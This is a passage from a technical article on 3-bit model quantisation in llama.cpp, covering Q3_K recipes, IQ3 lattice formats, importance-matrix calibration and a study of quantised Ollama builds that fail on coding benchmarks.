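| `attn_v` | 1.7% | Q3_K | Q4_K, but Q5_K in the first two layers | Q5_K |
| `attn_output` | 6.7% | Q3_K | Q4_K | Q5_K |
| `ffn_down` | 23.4% | Q3_K | Q4_K, but Q5_K in the first two layers | Q5_K |
| Output matrix | 6.5% | Q6_K | Q6_K | Q6_K |

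More than a third of the weights in the M and L files are therefore not in a 3-bit format. Most of the extra size comes from `ffn_down`. The L file is 627 MiB larger than the S file (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), with 462 MiB from `ffn_down`, 132 MiB from `attn_output` and 33 MiB from `attn_v`.

`attn_v` is a good candidate for more bits because it is small. In many recent models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which makes `attn_v` much smaller than `attn_q`. According to a developer's comment in whisper.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, a copy of the same file in a related speech-recognition program, the matrix is eight times smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model, so more bits there improve accuracy with almost no increase in model size. In those models the rules store `attn_v` as Q5_K even in the S recipe.

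The choice of layers is based on experiments. In *Quantization imrovements for k_quants* (August 2023), Kawrakow tried Q5_K instead of Q4_K for `attn_v` and `ffn_down` in the first two layers of the M recipe. The Llama 2 file grew by 0.5%, from 3.057 to 3.071 GB, and perplexity fell by 1.6%, from 6.1371 to 6.0387. The M recipe still uses Q5_K for these tensors. Using Q5_K for the same tensors in the S recipe increased the file size by 1.1% and lowered perplexity by only 0.7%, and the current S recipe leaves them at Q3_K.

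Some of the rules look accidental. For models with eight experts, such as Mixtral-8x7B, the S and M recipes store `attn_output` as Q5_K, but the L recipe leaves it at Q3_K.

### Bits per weight in the finished files

Kurt reports a size of 15,317.02 MiB for the 16-bit file of Llama-3.1-8B, from which the effective bits per weight of each quantised file follow:

bits per weight = 16 × quantised size ÷ 15,317.02

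| Recipe | File size | Bits per weight from the file size | Bits per weight in Kurt's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3_K_S | 3,487.27 MiB | 3.64 | 3.4 |
| Q3_K_M | 3,825.27 MiB | 4.00 | 3.5 |
| Q3_K_L | 4,114.27 MiB | 4.30 | 3.6 |

The bits-per-weight figures in Kurt's text are too low for these files, but the file sizes are right. Multiplying the number of weights in each matrix by the bits per weight of its format gives the same three totals. The sizes also match llama.cpp's documentation, which lists 3.6429, 3.9960 and 4.2979 bits per weight. The lowest figure in the text, 3.4, is close to the 3.4375 bits of the Q3_K format, so it may leave out the tensors that the recipes store at higher precision. Kurt's text also describes the S recipe as having smaller metadata, but each Q3_K super-block has 14 bytes of scales in all three recipes.

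The difference matters when choosing a file for a machine with little memory. At 3.6 bits per weight, the L file would take up 3.6 GB, but it takes up 4.3 GB. It is 18% larger than the S file and closer in size to Q4_K_S, which uses 4.67 bits per weight.

The same recipe gives different figures for different models. llama.cpp's *quantize*, an older version of the documentation, lists these values for Llama 2:

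| Model | Q3_K_S | Q3_K_M | Q3_K_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.50 | 3.91 | 4.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.48 | 3.89 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.47 | 3.85 | 4.19 |

The S figure is higher for Llama-3.1-8B mainly because its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, compared with 32,000 in Llama 2. The output matrix, which all three recipes store as Q6_K, has a row for every token, so it makes up a larger share of the model. With the `--pure` option, which stores every matrix in the same format, Llama-3.1-8B would come to about 3.44 bits per weight.

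### Rows that do not divide by 256

A super-block cannot extend past the end of a row, because llama.cpp multiplies matrices row by row. When llama.cpp multiplies activations by K-quants, it also rounds the activations in matching groups of 256, as *Designing Efficient LLM Accelerators for Edge Devices* describes. The rows of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 or 14,336 weights, which make 16 or 56 super-blocks. The older OpenLLaMA-3B has rows of 3,200 and 8,640 weights, neither of which is a multiple of 256.

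The developers first addressed this in 2023 by adding an option to compile llama.cpp with super-blocks of 64 weights. Smaller super-blocks need more bits per weight for scales, so llama.cpp's *k-quants : support for super-block size of 64* shortened the scales in this version of Q3_K from 8 bits to 4. For OpenLLaMA-3B in Q3_K_S, that reduced the file from 1.53 to 1.44 GB and raised perplexity only from 8.6131 to 8.6352. However, users had to compile the program themselves to run these files, and some models still did not fit. A commenter in walking-octupus's thread *k-quants are now unblocked by ggerganov/llama.cpp/pull/2001* noted that one model had a dimension of 32,001, which is not divisible by 64, and preferred a newer fix that needed no special compilation and made files only 1–2% larger.

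In October 2023 the project merged a more general solution by KerfuffleV2 (2023), in *Allow quantizing k-quants to fall back when tensor size incompatible*. If a row does not divide by 256, `llama-quantize` now stores that tensor in an older format with blocks of 32. llama.cpp's rules choose a larger format each time:

| Format in the recipe | Bits per weight | Fallback | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
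| Q3_K | 3.44 | Q4_0 | 4.5 |
| Q4_K | 4.5 | Q5_0 | 5.5 |
| Q5_K | 5.5 | Q5_1 | 6.0 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | Q8_0 | 8.5 |

If the row does not divide by 32 either, which is rare, the tensor stays at 16 bits.

If only a few of a model's tensors fall back, the file grows only slightly. In OpenLLaMA-3B, every matrix falls back, so a file made today with the Q3_K_S recipe would contain no Q3_K tensors and would need more than 4.5 bits per weight. The file name would still include Q3_K_S, but a good score for that file would not be evidence about 3-bit rounding. `llama-quantize` prints a warning for each tensor that falls back, but someone who downloads the file has to check its tensor types to find out.

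## The IQ3 formats, which store weights in groups from a fixed table

Q3_K rounds each of the 16 weights in a block separately once it has a scale for the block, whereas the I-quants, whose names begin with IQ, round small groups of weights together. At 3 bits, the encoder takes the magnitudes of four neighbouring weights, finds a close match in a fixed table and stores the position of that match. Kawrakow, who also worked on the K-quants, added the first of these 3-bit formats, IQ3_XXS, to llama.cpp in January 2024, in *SOTA 3-bit quants*.

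### Why rounding weights together can help

The idea is easiest to picture with two weights. If we ignore their signs and plot the size of the first on a horizontal axis and the size of the second on a vertical one, every pair is a point in a square. Four bits can label 16 points. If the encoder rounds the two weights separately, each gets two bits and so four possible sizes, and the 16 points form a regular four-by-four grid.

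That grid suits real weights badly, because small weights are much more common than large ones. If the weights follow a normal distribution and the square extends to 2.4 standard deviations, about 20% of pairs are closest to the grid point nearest the origin, and only about 0.5% are closest to the point in the opposite corner, where both weights are large. A table of 16 freely chosen points can leave most of that corner empty and put more points where pairs are common.

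The arrangement of the points also affects the error. In a square grid, the middle of each square is relatively far from all four corners. Staggering the rows turns the square cells into a honeycomb, which lowers the mean squared error by about 4% for the same number of points per unit of area. The gain is larger for larger groups. The D4 lattice lowers the error by about 8% for groups of four weights, and the E8 lattice lowers it by about 14% for groups of eight. D4 contains the points whose four coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum.

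E8 is better in theory, but Kawrakow chose D4 because an E8 table would have been too large to read quickly. IQ3_XXS uses two bits per weight to store the weights' sizes. At that rate, a group of eight weights would need a 16-bit position and a table of 65,536 patterns, or 512 KB at one byte per weight, compared with 1 KB for the D4 table.

### IQ3_XXS, at 3.0625 bits per weight

Each weight in IQ3_XXS has one of eight sizes: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 times the step for its block. Four weights have 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations of sizes, and the table contains 256 of them, so one byte identifies each combination. To choose the 256, Kawrakow quantised several models and looked for the set closest to the D4 lattice points that occurred in them. Small sizes are more common in the table. In the source code of *SOTA 3-bit quants*, the fourth weight has size 1 in 58 combinations and size 15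 in 21.

A block of 32 weights contains eight groups of four. It needs 8 × 8 = 64 bits for the patterns, 4 × 7 = 28 bits for the signs and 4 bits for a scale:

(64 + 28 + 4) ÷ 32 = 3 bits per weight

Eight blocks form a super-block of 256 weights, as in Q3_K, with one 16-bit scale factor for all of them:

3 + 16/256 = 3.0625 bits per weight

A super-block therefore takes up 98 bytes, compared with 110 for Q3_K. To decode a weight, the program calculates

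ŵ = ± d × (2s + 1) × m

where d is the 16-bit scale factor, s the block's 4-bit scale (0 to 15) and m the size from the table. Each weight has 16 possible values, as many as in a 4-bit format, but only one in sixteen combinations of four sizes is available. Zero is not among the values, so even the smallest weight comes back as plus or minus one step.

The file stores only positions in the table, and the table itself is part of llama.cpp, so two programs with different tables would recover different weights from the same file. This happened on a small scale when Kawrakow's code entered llama.cpp. Gerganov found that a Mac's GPU and CPU decoded some weights differently, and suspected floating-point rounding. The source code points to a different cause. The CPU's table had 15.5 as its largest magnitude, while the table for Apple GPUs still had 15. The mismatched values in Gerganov's test differ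 by exactly the ratio of 15.5 to 15.

### What the parity rule costs

IQ3_XXS stores only seven signs for each group of eight weights, which saves an eighth of a bit per weight. The format requires an even number of negative weights in each group, so the program can work out the eighth sign from the other seven. In 2026 the developers made this step faster on Nvidia cards by counting bits instead of reading the signs from a table (llama.cpp, *cuda*).

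If positive and negative signs are equally likely, half of all groups break the rule. The encoder then reverses one sign, choosing the weight for which importance times squared value is smallest. That weight usually gets the smallest size, a, with the wrong sign. Its error is then |w| + a, whereas with the right sign it would have been the difference between |w| and a. The squared error rises by

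(|w| + a)² − (|w| − a)² = 4|w|a

so the cost is close to zero if the group contains a weight very near zero.

The eight weights from the Q3_K example have three negative signs and so break the rule. With a step of 0.0052, which is 0.078 ÷ 15, the program recovers:

| Weight | Size | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 5 | 0.0260 | 0.0050 |
| −0.012 | 1 | −0.0052 | −0.0068 |
| 0.054 | 11 | 0.0572 | −0.0032 |
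| −0.078 | 15 (decoded as 15.5) | −0.0806 | 0.0026 |
| 0.007 | 1 | −0.0052 | 0.0122 |
| 0.022 | 5 | 0.0260 | −0.0040 |
| −0.040 | 7 | −0.0364 | −0.0036 |
| 0.015 | 3 | 0.0156 | −0.0006 |

Rounded separately, −0.012 would have had size 3, but the table has no pattern 5, 3, 11, 15, so it gets size 1 from the nearest pattern, 5, 1, 11, 15. The reversed sign of 0.007 adds more error, over half of the mean squared error of 33.3 millionths. With the right sign, the mean squared error would have been 15.1 millionths, well below the 27.1 of Q3_K. The real encoder tries 31 starting steps for each block of 32 weights and keeps the best, so it would often do better than this example.

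### IQ3_S and IQ3_M

A month later, *IQ3_S* (Kawrakow, 2024) added a larger format that drops the parity rule and doubles the number of patterns. The table compares the two formats for one block of 32 weights.

| | IQ3_XXS | IQ3_S |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the table | 256 | 512 |
| Bits for the patterns | 64 | 72 |
| Bits for the signs | 28 | 32 |
| Bits for the block scale | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the 16-bit scale factor | 2 | 2 |
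| Total bits | 98 | 110 |
| Bits per weight | 3.0625 | 3.4375 |

IQ3_S uses exactly as many bits per weight as Q3_K, so the two formats are direct alternatives. The IQ3_S table also has patterns outside the D4 lattice, such as 3, 1, 1, 1.

In *ggml : IQ3_S improvements*, Kawrakow later replaced the table with one that lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.1653 to 5.1340 at a context of 4,096 tokens. Files made before that change store positions in the old table, so a current version of llama.cpp would decode them incorrectly.

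IQ3_M is a recipe, like Q3_K_M, and has no block format of its own. In Kawrakow's code, it stores most tensors as IQ3_S but uses Q4_K for `attn_v`, `attn_output` and the `ffn_down` matrices in the first eighth of the layers. The average is about 3.66 bits per weight. The IQ3_S recipe already uses Q4_K for `attn_v` in models where at least four attention heads share a set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B is one of these, so its IQ3_M file differs from its IQ3_S file only in `attn_output` and four `ffn_down` matrices.

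### Perplexity when the formats were new

Kawrakow compared IQ3_XXS with Q3_K_XS, a short-lived mix of Q3_K and the 2-bit Q2_K that he had introduced a week earlier in *Add Q3_K_XS* (2024). The figures below are for Llama 2 70B at a context of 512 tokens. All the files were quantised with an importance matrix, which low-bit formats depend on heavily. A GiB is 1,024 MiB.

| File | Size | Perplexity |
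|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 23.71 GiB | 4.0039 |
| IQ3_XXS | 25.17 GiB | 3.7268 |
| Q3_K_XS | 26.31 GiB | 3.7808 |
| Q3_K_S | 27.86 GiB | 3.6603 |

For all nine models in the comparison, IQ3_XXS files were about 3–4% smaller than Q3_K_XS files and had 1–2% lower perplexity. Q3_K_S had the lowest perplexity for the 70B model, but its file was 11% larger than the IQ3_XXS file. By linear interpolation between the two Q3_K files, matching IQ3_XXS's perplexity of 3.7268 would take a file of about 27.0 GiB, so the fixed table saved roughly 7%. Artefact2, a user in the same discussion, measured KL divergence on a 34-billion-parameter model and thought that IQ3_XXS made both Q3_K files obsolete. The 70B figures support this for Q3_K_XS but not for Q3_K_S.

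These perplexities are only comparable at the same context length. The IQ3_XXS file of Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 6.0578 at 512 tokens and 5.0700 at 4,096, because a model predicts better with more preceding text. One commenter compared the 512-token figure with a 4,096-token result for a 2-bit file and was puzzled that the 2-bit file seemed better.

For files of equal size, beebopkim (2024), in *Benchmarks for lots of quantization types in llama.cpp*, tested Llama-2-7B-chat, whose 16-bit perplexity was 7.4924:

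| File | Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| IQ3_XXS | 2.41 GiB | 8.2039 |
| IQ3_S | 2.75 GiB | 7.7904 |
| Q3_K_S | 2.75 GiB | 8.0321 |
| IQ3_M | 2.90 GiB | 7.7695 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.07 GiB | 7.6854 |

The increase over the original is 4.0% for IQ3_S and 7.2% for Q3_K_S. However, beebopkim used an importance matrix only for the I-quants, so the gap overstates the benefit of the IQ3_S format itself. Kawrakow's comparison is fairer but doesn't include an IQ3_S file, and both comparisons predate Llama 3.

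AQLM is a research method that fits a separate table to every tensor. At a context of 4,096, its published 3-bit perplexities for the three sizes of Llama 2 were 5.46, 4.83 and 3.36, compared with 5.37, 4.69 and 3.28 for IQ3_XXS. Kawrakow did not count this as an advantage for IQ3_XXS, because llama.cpp's perplexities for these models come out about 3% lower than those from the researchers' tools. The methods differed more in the computation they required, since AQLM needed a training run on a graphics card, while IQ3_XXS took a minute and a half on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model.

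### Why table lookups are slow on ordinary processors

A processor can unpack 32 Q3_K weights at once, but the IQ3 formats need a table read for every four weights. For each block of 32, the original IQ3_XXS code for Intel and AMD processors makes eight reads for the sizes and four for the signs, then combines the results. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.7 billion table reads per token for the sizes alone.

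The delay can outweigh the benefit of a smaller file. While developing a 4.25-bit format, Kawrakow tried storing two attention matrices in each layer as IQ3_S. According to llama.cpp's *IQ4_XS*, generation slowed from 28.8 to 21.7 tokens per second on an Apple M2 Max and from 15.8 to 14.5 on an AMD Ryzen 7950X, although both processors had fewer bytes to read. Kawrakow undid the change. On an Nvidia card, the smaller version was slightly faster, at 135 tokens per second instead of 133.

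Recent graphics cards handle the lookups well. On Apple's graphics processors, for example, llama.cpp first copies the table into fast memory on the chip. In beebopkim's tests on an Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti, IQ3_S generated 76.3 tokens per second and Q3_K_S generated 75.8. On the graphics processor of an M1 Max, IQ3_S was 12% faster than Q3_K_S. If a user keeps some layers in main memory, the lookups still slow those layers down, because the CPU runs them.

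### Newer 3-bit formats

Kawrakow later developed new formats in *ik_llama.cpp*, a separate version of the program. One of them, IQ3_K, again rounds each weight separately, but to one of eight unevenly spaced values. The table of eight values fits in one processor register, so one instruction can look up many weights at once. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, Kawrakow reports that IQ3_K was about as accurate as IQ3_S on Llama-3.1-70B at nearly the same size. On a Ryzen 7950X, IQ3_K processed prompts 6.45 times as fast as IQ3_S in llama.cpp and generated text 2.37 times as fast, though other optimisations in *ik_llama.cpp* may account for part of the difference.

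Kawrakow had suspected that the I-quants' limited set of patterns helps by preventing the encoder from fitting a few weights closely while fitting more important ones less well. IQ3_K has no such limit and performs equally well, so a table of groups is not the only way to improve on Q3_K. Uneven spacing also gives common sizes more of the available values, which was one of the two advantages in the two-weight picture. In April 2025, Kawrakow's *Quantization improvements (2)* made the IQ3_K encoder up to 40% faster and lowered perplexity for models that are hard to quantise, such as the Llama 3 series.

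Another addition, IQ3_KT, is a trellis format, which means the program calculates a group's values from the stored code instead of looking them up. In early 2-bit tests, Kawrakow (2024) found a smaller rounding error than with an I-quant of the same size, but then noticed that the two errors had been weighted differently, so they were not comparable. The calculation also produces floating-point numbers, and Kawrakow expected that converting them to integers would use up any time saved by fast integer multiplication.

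People now publish large models in ik_llama.cpp's formats. A recipe in *GLM 5.3 GGUF* (2026), for a mixture-of-experts model, stores nearly all the experts' `ffn_gate` and `ffn_up` matrices in IQ3_KS, another 3-bit format, and their `ffn_down` matrices in the 4-bit IQ4_KS. It uses more bits for the token embeddings and the output matrix, which it stores in IQ5_K and IQ6_K. Standard llama.cpp cannot run the file, so users have to install ik_llama.cpp.

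A different modified version addresses matrices whose row lengths are not divisible by 256. The IQ3 formats, like Q3_K, cannot store these matrices, so llama.cpp stores them at 4.5 bits per weight instead. *IQ2 NL IQ3 NL Test Models* (2026) describes a model in which this affected 90 of the 122 matrices, and even a nominally 2-bit file came to about 4.5 bits per weight. The new IQ3_NL format avoids this by storing weights in independent blocks of 32, with unevenly spaced values, at 3.5 bits per weight.

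## The importance matrix, and 3-bit files that fail without it

The encoders for Q3_K and the IQ3 formats search for scales that minimise a weighted sum of squared rounding errors. An importance matrix improves this search with measurements of how large each input to a layer tends to be on sample text. Taking these measurements is called calibration. The matrix usually makes a 3-bit file slightly better, but without it, one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, solved none of the test problems at 3 bits.

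### Weighting errors by activations

Each output of a layer is a sum of weights times activations, Σ wⱼxⱼ. If rounding changes each weight by eⱼ, the output changes by Σ eⱼxⱼ, so the same rounding error does more damage where the activation is usually large. Averaging the squared change over many tokens gives

E[(Σ eⱼxⱼ)²] = Σ eⱼ² E[xⱼ²] + Σ eⱼeₖ E[xⱼxₖ]

where E is the average over the sample text and the last sum runs over all pairs of different inputs j and k. llama.cpp drops these cross terms:

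expected squared error ≈ Σ eⱼ²mⱼ, with mⱼ = E[xⱼ²]

The importance matrix consists of the averages mⱼ. Rounding each weight to the nearest value without sample text treats every input as equally important, as *SchurQuant* (2026) points out, even if some inputs are nearly always close to zero.

Take a block of two weights, −0.38 and 0.05, with 3-bit integers from −4 to 3. Suppose the second activation is typically four times as large as the first, so that the mean squares are 1 and 16. In both cases below, the best integers are −4 and 1, and the formula for the best step, Δ = Σawq ÷ Σaq², gives:

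| Importance of the two weights | Step | Recovered weights | Sum of squared weight errors | Expected squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0924 | −0.3694, 0.0924 | 0.0019 | 0.0288 |
| 1 and 16 | 0.0725 | −0.2900, 0.0725 | 0.0086 | 0.0162 |

The smaller step clips the first weight but recovers the second more accurately. The squared error in the weights more than quadruples, yet the expected squared error in the output falls by 44%. The real encoder also multiplies mⱼ by a factor that rises with the size of the weight, so large weights still count somewhat more.

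The last column assumes that the two activations are uncorrelated. If the second were always four times the first, the squared output error would average 0.0324 with either step, and the importance matrix would not help. *QAM-W* (2026) calls this kind of formula a diagonal approximation because it ignores correlations between inputs. Recording the correlations would take much more space. The `attn_q` matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 inputs, which need one average each but form about 8.4 million pairs.

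GPTQ, a research method from 2022, does use the correlations. After rounding some of the weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. It still did slightly worse than an importance matrix in vLLM's documentation, which gives perplexities for 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 6.24. Plain rounding scored 6.96, GPTQ 6.92, and rounding with scales chosen by an importance matrix 6.85. Combining the matrix with GPTQ gave 6.83. The ranking may be different at 3 bits.

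### Making and using the matrix

```
llama-imatrix -m llama-bf16.gguf -f sample.txt -o imatrix.gguf
llama-quantize --imatrix imatrix.gguf llama-bf16.gguf llama-Q3_K_M.gguf Q3_K_M 8
```

The first command runs the 16-bit model on a text file and averages the squares of the activations that enter each matrix. A graphics card makes this much faster. All the weights in one column of a matrix multiply the same activation, so they share an average. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.2 million averages for its 8 billion weights, and they fit in a file of about 5 MB. The program leaves out the output matrix by default because, according to llama.cpp's manual, quantising that matrix typically works better without importance data.

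The importance matrix only affects the choice of scales and integers within each block. Files made with and without it have the same formats and practically the same size, and run at the same speed. Many people mistakenly believe that the matrix determines how many bits each weight gets. Colin Kealty, who publishes GGUF files on Hugging Face as bartowski, had repeated this and later posted a correction.

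For a typical model the benefit is moderate. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* compares copies of Llama 3 8B, whose 16-bit perplexity is 6.23:

| Format | Perplexity without a matrix | Perplexity with a matrix | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 6.41 | 6.38 | 14% |
| Q3_K_L | 6.79 | 6.67 | 21% |
| Q3_K_M | 6.89 | 6.73 | 23% |
| Q3_K_S | 7.86 | 7.60 | 16% |
| Q2_K | 9.75 | 8.65 | 31% |

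Q3_K_M with a matrix has lower perplexity than Q3_K_L without one, although its file is 7% smaller. The sample text and the test text both came from Wikipedia, so the benefit on other kinds of text could be smaller.

### Seven Ollama builds that do not work

Ollama's library lists each build of a model under its own tag. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) took 15 model families and tested all 305 tags that met three conditions: the model could follow instructions and write code, the tag named its quantisation format, and the file was no larger than 8 GB. Fourteen of these tags were unquantised 16-bit builds.

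The test problems came from HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks with automatic checks. Each build first attempted 15 easy ones. A build became a suspect if it solved at most two, while high-precision builds of the same model typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then ran the suspects on all 164 problems and classed a build as non-functional if it solved fewer than 10%. Seven did:

| Model | Non-functional builds | Problems solved, out of 164 |
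|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M, Q3_K_L | 0 each |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Q2_K | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q2_K, Q3_K_S | 0 and 6 |

The seven failed builds were 2.3% of the total, but all seven were among the 48 builds that used Q2_K or Q3_K recipes for models of at most 4 billion parameters, so about one in seven of that group failed. Patodiya defined the group after seeing the results, so this rate is a less reliable forecast for other models.

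The broken builds still write text at normal speed. When the task was to return the length of a string, the Q3_K_M build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, but no code to do it. The Q2_K build produced unrelated words and then repeated "program" until it reached the length limit.

The short screening test probably missed few failures this severe. Patodiya gave further problems to 66 builds that had passed it, and each solved at least 17. But the problems cover only Python, so a build could pass and still be bad at other tasks.

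### The same weights with and without calibration

A corrupted file or a faulty conversion could explain results like these, so Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' original weights, without an importance matrix. The four Qwen rebuilds matched Ollama's files in all 434 tensors and gave identical answers on the 15 problems. The Phi-3.5-mini rebuild matched in all 197 tensors after Patodiya copied the older recipe used in Ollama's file. Singh and colleagues had also found that Phi build unusable, but left open whether it had been quantised incorrectly or the model could not withstand so much compression.

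An earlier version of *Broken on Arrival* called the Qwen and Phi files defective because it compared them with bartowski's builds, which use an importance matrix. A GitHub user, mitoyosh, then suggested that calibration might explain the difference. To test this, Patodiya made new builds with the same weights, software and recipe, but added an importance matrix from about 51,000 tokens of either Wikipedia articles or Python code. The table shows the HumanEval+ results and the perplexities on Wikipedia text. Where a cell has two figures separated by a slash, the first is for the Wikipedia matrix and the second for the code matrix.

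| Build | Perplexity without a matrix | Perplexity with a matrix | Problems solved without a matrix | Problems solved with a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-3B** | | | | |
| Q2_K | 66,391 | 14.4 / 14.9 | 0 | 106 / 113 |
| Q3_K_S | 920 | 214 / 217 | 0 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 333 | 72.7 / 70.8 | 0 | 76 / 89 |
| Q3_K_L | 373 | About 70 | 0 | 80 / 86 |
| Q4_K_M | 12.1 | – | 132 | – |
| 16-bit original | 11.5 | – | – | – |
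| **Phi-3.5-mini** | | | | |
| Q2_K, Ollama's older recipe | 184.1 | – | 0 | – |
| Q2_K, current recipe | 12.3 | 10.4 / 10.5 | 21 | 37 |
| Q3_K_S | – | 8.9 / 8.8 | 35 | 46 |
| Q3_K_M | – | 7.7 / 7.7 | 61 | 76 |
| Q4_K_M | 7.2 | – | 74 | – |
| 16-bit original | 6.9 | – | – | – |

Calibration made three of the four Qwen formats usable, though none matched the 4-bit build. The exception was Q3_K_S, where the range covers all the calibrated builds that Patodiya tested and the best solved only 30 problems. bartowski's calibrated builds gave similar results for the other formats, solving 104 problems with Q2_K, 81 with Q3_K_M and 77 with Q3_K_L.

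Qwen's own Q3_K_M build did much better, solving 125 problems. It is labelled in its metadata as AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation), which scales up the important columns of a matrix before rounding and scales down the matching activations to compensate. Qwen's guide suggests either AWQ or an importance matrix when the quantisation error is too large. But the file also stores a separate output matrix, which the other builds lack, so its higher score may not come from AWQ alone.

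The calibrated 2-bit build (Q2_K) of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved more problems than any of Patodiya's calibrated 3-bit builds, and Patodiya does not know why. The Q2_K build has about 1.3 times the perplexity of the original model, compared with about 6 times for Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L. Q2_K and Q4_K store a minimum for each block, but Q3_K does not. That might matter if this model has blocks whose weights lie mostly on one side of zero, though Patodiya did not test this. But Ollama's Q4_0 build also has no minimums, and it solved all 15 screening problems without a matrix.

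It is also unclear how much of the recovery comes from the activation data, because `llama-quantize` searches more thoroughly for scales in Q2_K and Q3_K when the user supplies an importance matrix. A matrix with all its entries equal would separate the two effects, but Patodiya did not test one.

Model size alone does not explain the failures. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B is half as large, and Ollama made its builds in the same way, without a matrix, yet they solved 13 to 15 of the 15 screening problems. The Q2_K build did show damage on a harder set, solving 10 of 49 problems compared with 28 for Q4_0. The 0.5B model does not count as further evidence, because its "Q2_K" and "Q3_K" files use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. Its rows have 896 weights, which is not a multiple of 256, so many of its tensors fall back to 4-bit formats.

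For Phi-3.5-mini, much of the recovery came from a change in the recipe. Ollama's older Q2_K file stores 32 attention matrices as Q2_K, while current versions of llama.cpp use Q3_K for them. This change raised the average from 2.96 to 3.16 bits per weight, reduced perplexity from 184.1 to 12.3 and increased the number of problems solved from 0 to 21. The importance matrix then added another 16. At 3 bits, where the model already worked without the matrix, using it raised Q3_K_M from 61 to 76 problems, about level with the 4-bit build. Q3_K_S rose from 35 to 46, but that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

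Patodiya did not rebuild Llama-3.2-1B because Meta requires users to accept a licence before downloading the weights. An importance matrix may not be enough for this model, since Unsloth's Q2_K and Q3_K_S builds use one and solved only 1 and 4 of the 15 problems.

`llama-quantize` does not prevent such failures, because it requires an importance matrix for its smallest formats but not for Q2_K or the Q3_K recipes. Ollama was still distributing the five rebuilt files unchanged in October 2026, two months after the tests.

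### Missing templates and tokeniser settings

Two other files in the study performed badly for a reason unrelated to rounding. They were Q3_K_M and Q4_K_M builds of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by TheBloke, a prolific publisher of quantised models. They solved 5 and 6 of the 15 screening problems, respectively, while Ollama's builds of the same model in those formats each solved 14.

TheBloke's files contain no chat template, so Ollama used a generic one whose markers differ from those the model was trained on. Most answers ran on into an invented conversation until they reached the length limit. When Patodiya supplied the right template, the Q3_K_M build solved 98 of the 164 problems instead of 16, and the Q4_K_M build solved 101 instead of 18, so the template mattered far more than the choice between 3 and 4 bits.

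All 12 builds of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B in Ollama's library did badly. Even the 16-bit build solved only 16 of 164 problems, so comparing a 3-bit file with it would not have exposed the problem. These files lack a setting that controls how the program splits text before turning it into tokens, which changed 6–8% of the prompt tokens. But 14 builds of two other models lack the same setting and work, so Patodiya does not blame it for the low scores. The count of seven excludes this model because it has no working high-precision build to compare the low-bit builds with.

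### Whether the sample text biases a build

The averages in an importance matrix depend on the text used to compute them, so a matrix made from English prose could in principle preserve quality on English but reduce it on code or other languages. The amount of text seems to matter little. In llama.cpp's tests of Llama 3 8B in Q2_K, a matrix made from 1,000 tokens of Wikipedia lowered perplexity from 9.75 to 8.68, and one made from ten million tokens lowered it to 8.65. One likely reason is that many of the same inputs have large activations in almost any text.

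The kind of text used to build the importance matrix had a modest effect in Patodiya's tests. In each of the four formats, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 6 to 13 more Python problems with a matrix built from code than with one built from Wikipedia. The two matrices gave perplexities within 4% of each other on Wikipedia text, so using code did little harm to the model's performance on prose.

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, tested whether the language of the text used to make the importance matrix affects how well a quantised Llama 3.3 70B performs. They removed the non-English parts of bartowski's sample text, had GPT-4o translate the rest into Norwegian, and also made a Malayalam version. They used a matrix from each of the three texts to quantise the model to Q4_K_S, Q3_K_S and Q2_K_S, then tested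 the results on MixEval questions in English and Norwegian. The Norwegian matrix did not significantly improve the Norwegian scores, and the Malayalam matrix did not significantly lower the scores in either language.

This makes a strong language bias unlikely for that model, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed, because sampling error alone is about one percentage point with about 2,000 questions in each test. In the multiple-choice part, the model could answer with only a single token, so that part could not detect unnatural or ungrammatical Norwegian. The three texts also had nearly the same content. The model has 70 billion parameters, whereas the severe failures in Ollama's library all involved small models.

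Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to the choice of calibration text, because the program can only collect statistics for an expert when the model uses it. If a model sends each token to 10 of its 512 experts, an average expert receives about 1,000 of 51,200 tokens. A rarely used expert may receive none, which leaves the encoder with no activation data for that expert's weights.

Bartowski's *New imatrix dataset* describes a sample text designed partly to activate more of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Two parts are prose, including code and several languages, and three parts are tool-use conversations formatted with the chat template. In tests on seven models, mostly from the Qwen family, the choice of text had little predictable effect above about 4 bits per weight but a substantial one around Q2_K. The new text was only modestly better than the previous version, in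 some low-bit formats. Three-bit files lie between Q2_K and 4 bits, so for a mixture-of-experts model it is worth checking which text the publisher used.

### Recipes that choose the precision of each tensor

The S, M and L recipes assign formats by fixed rules, mostly according to a tensor's role and the layer it belongs to. Newer recipes fit the assignment to the individual model. If Eᵢ is the damage from storing tensor i in a given format and Sᵢ the space it takes, the aim is to

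minimise Σ Eᵢ, with Σ Sᵢ no larger than the target file size

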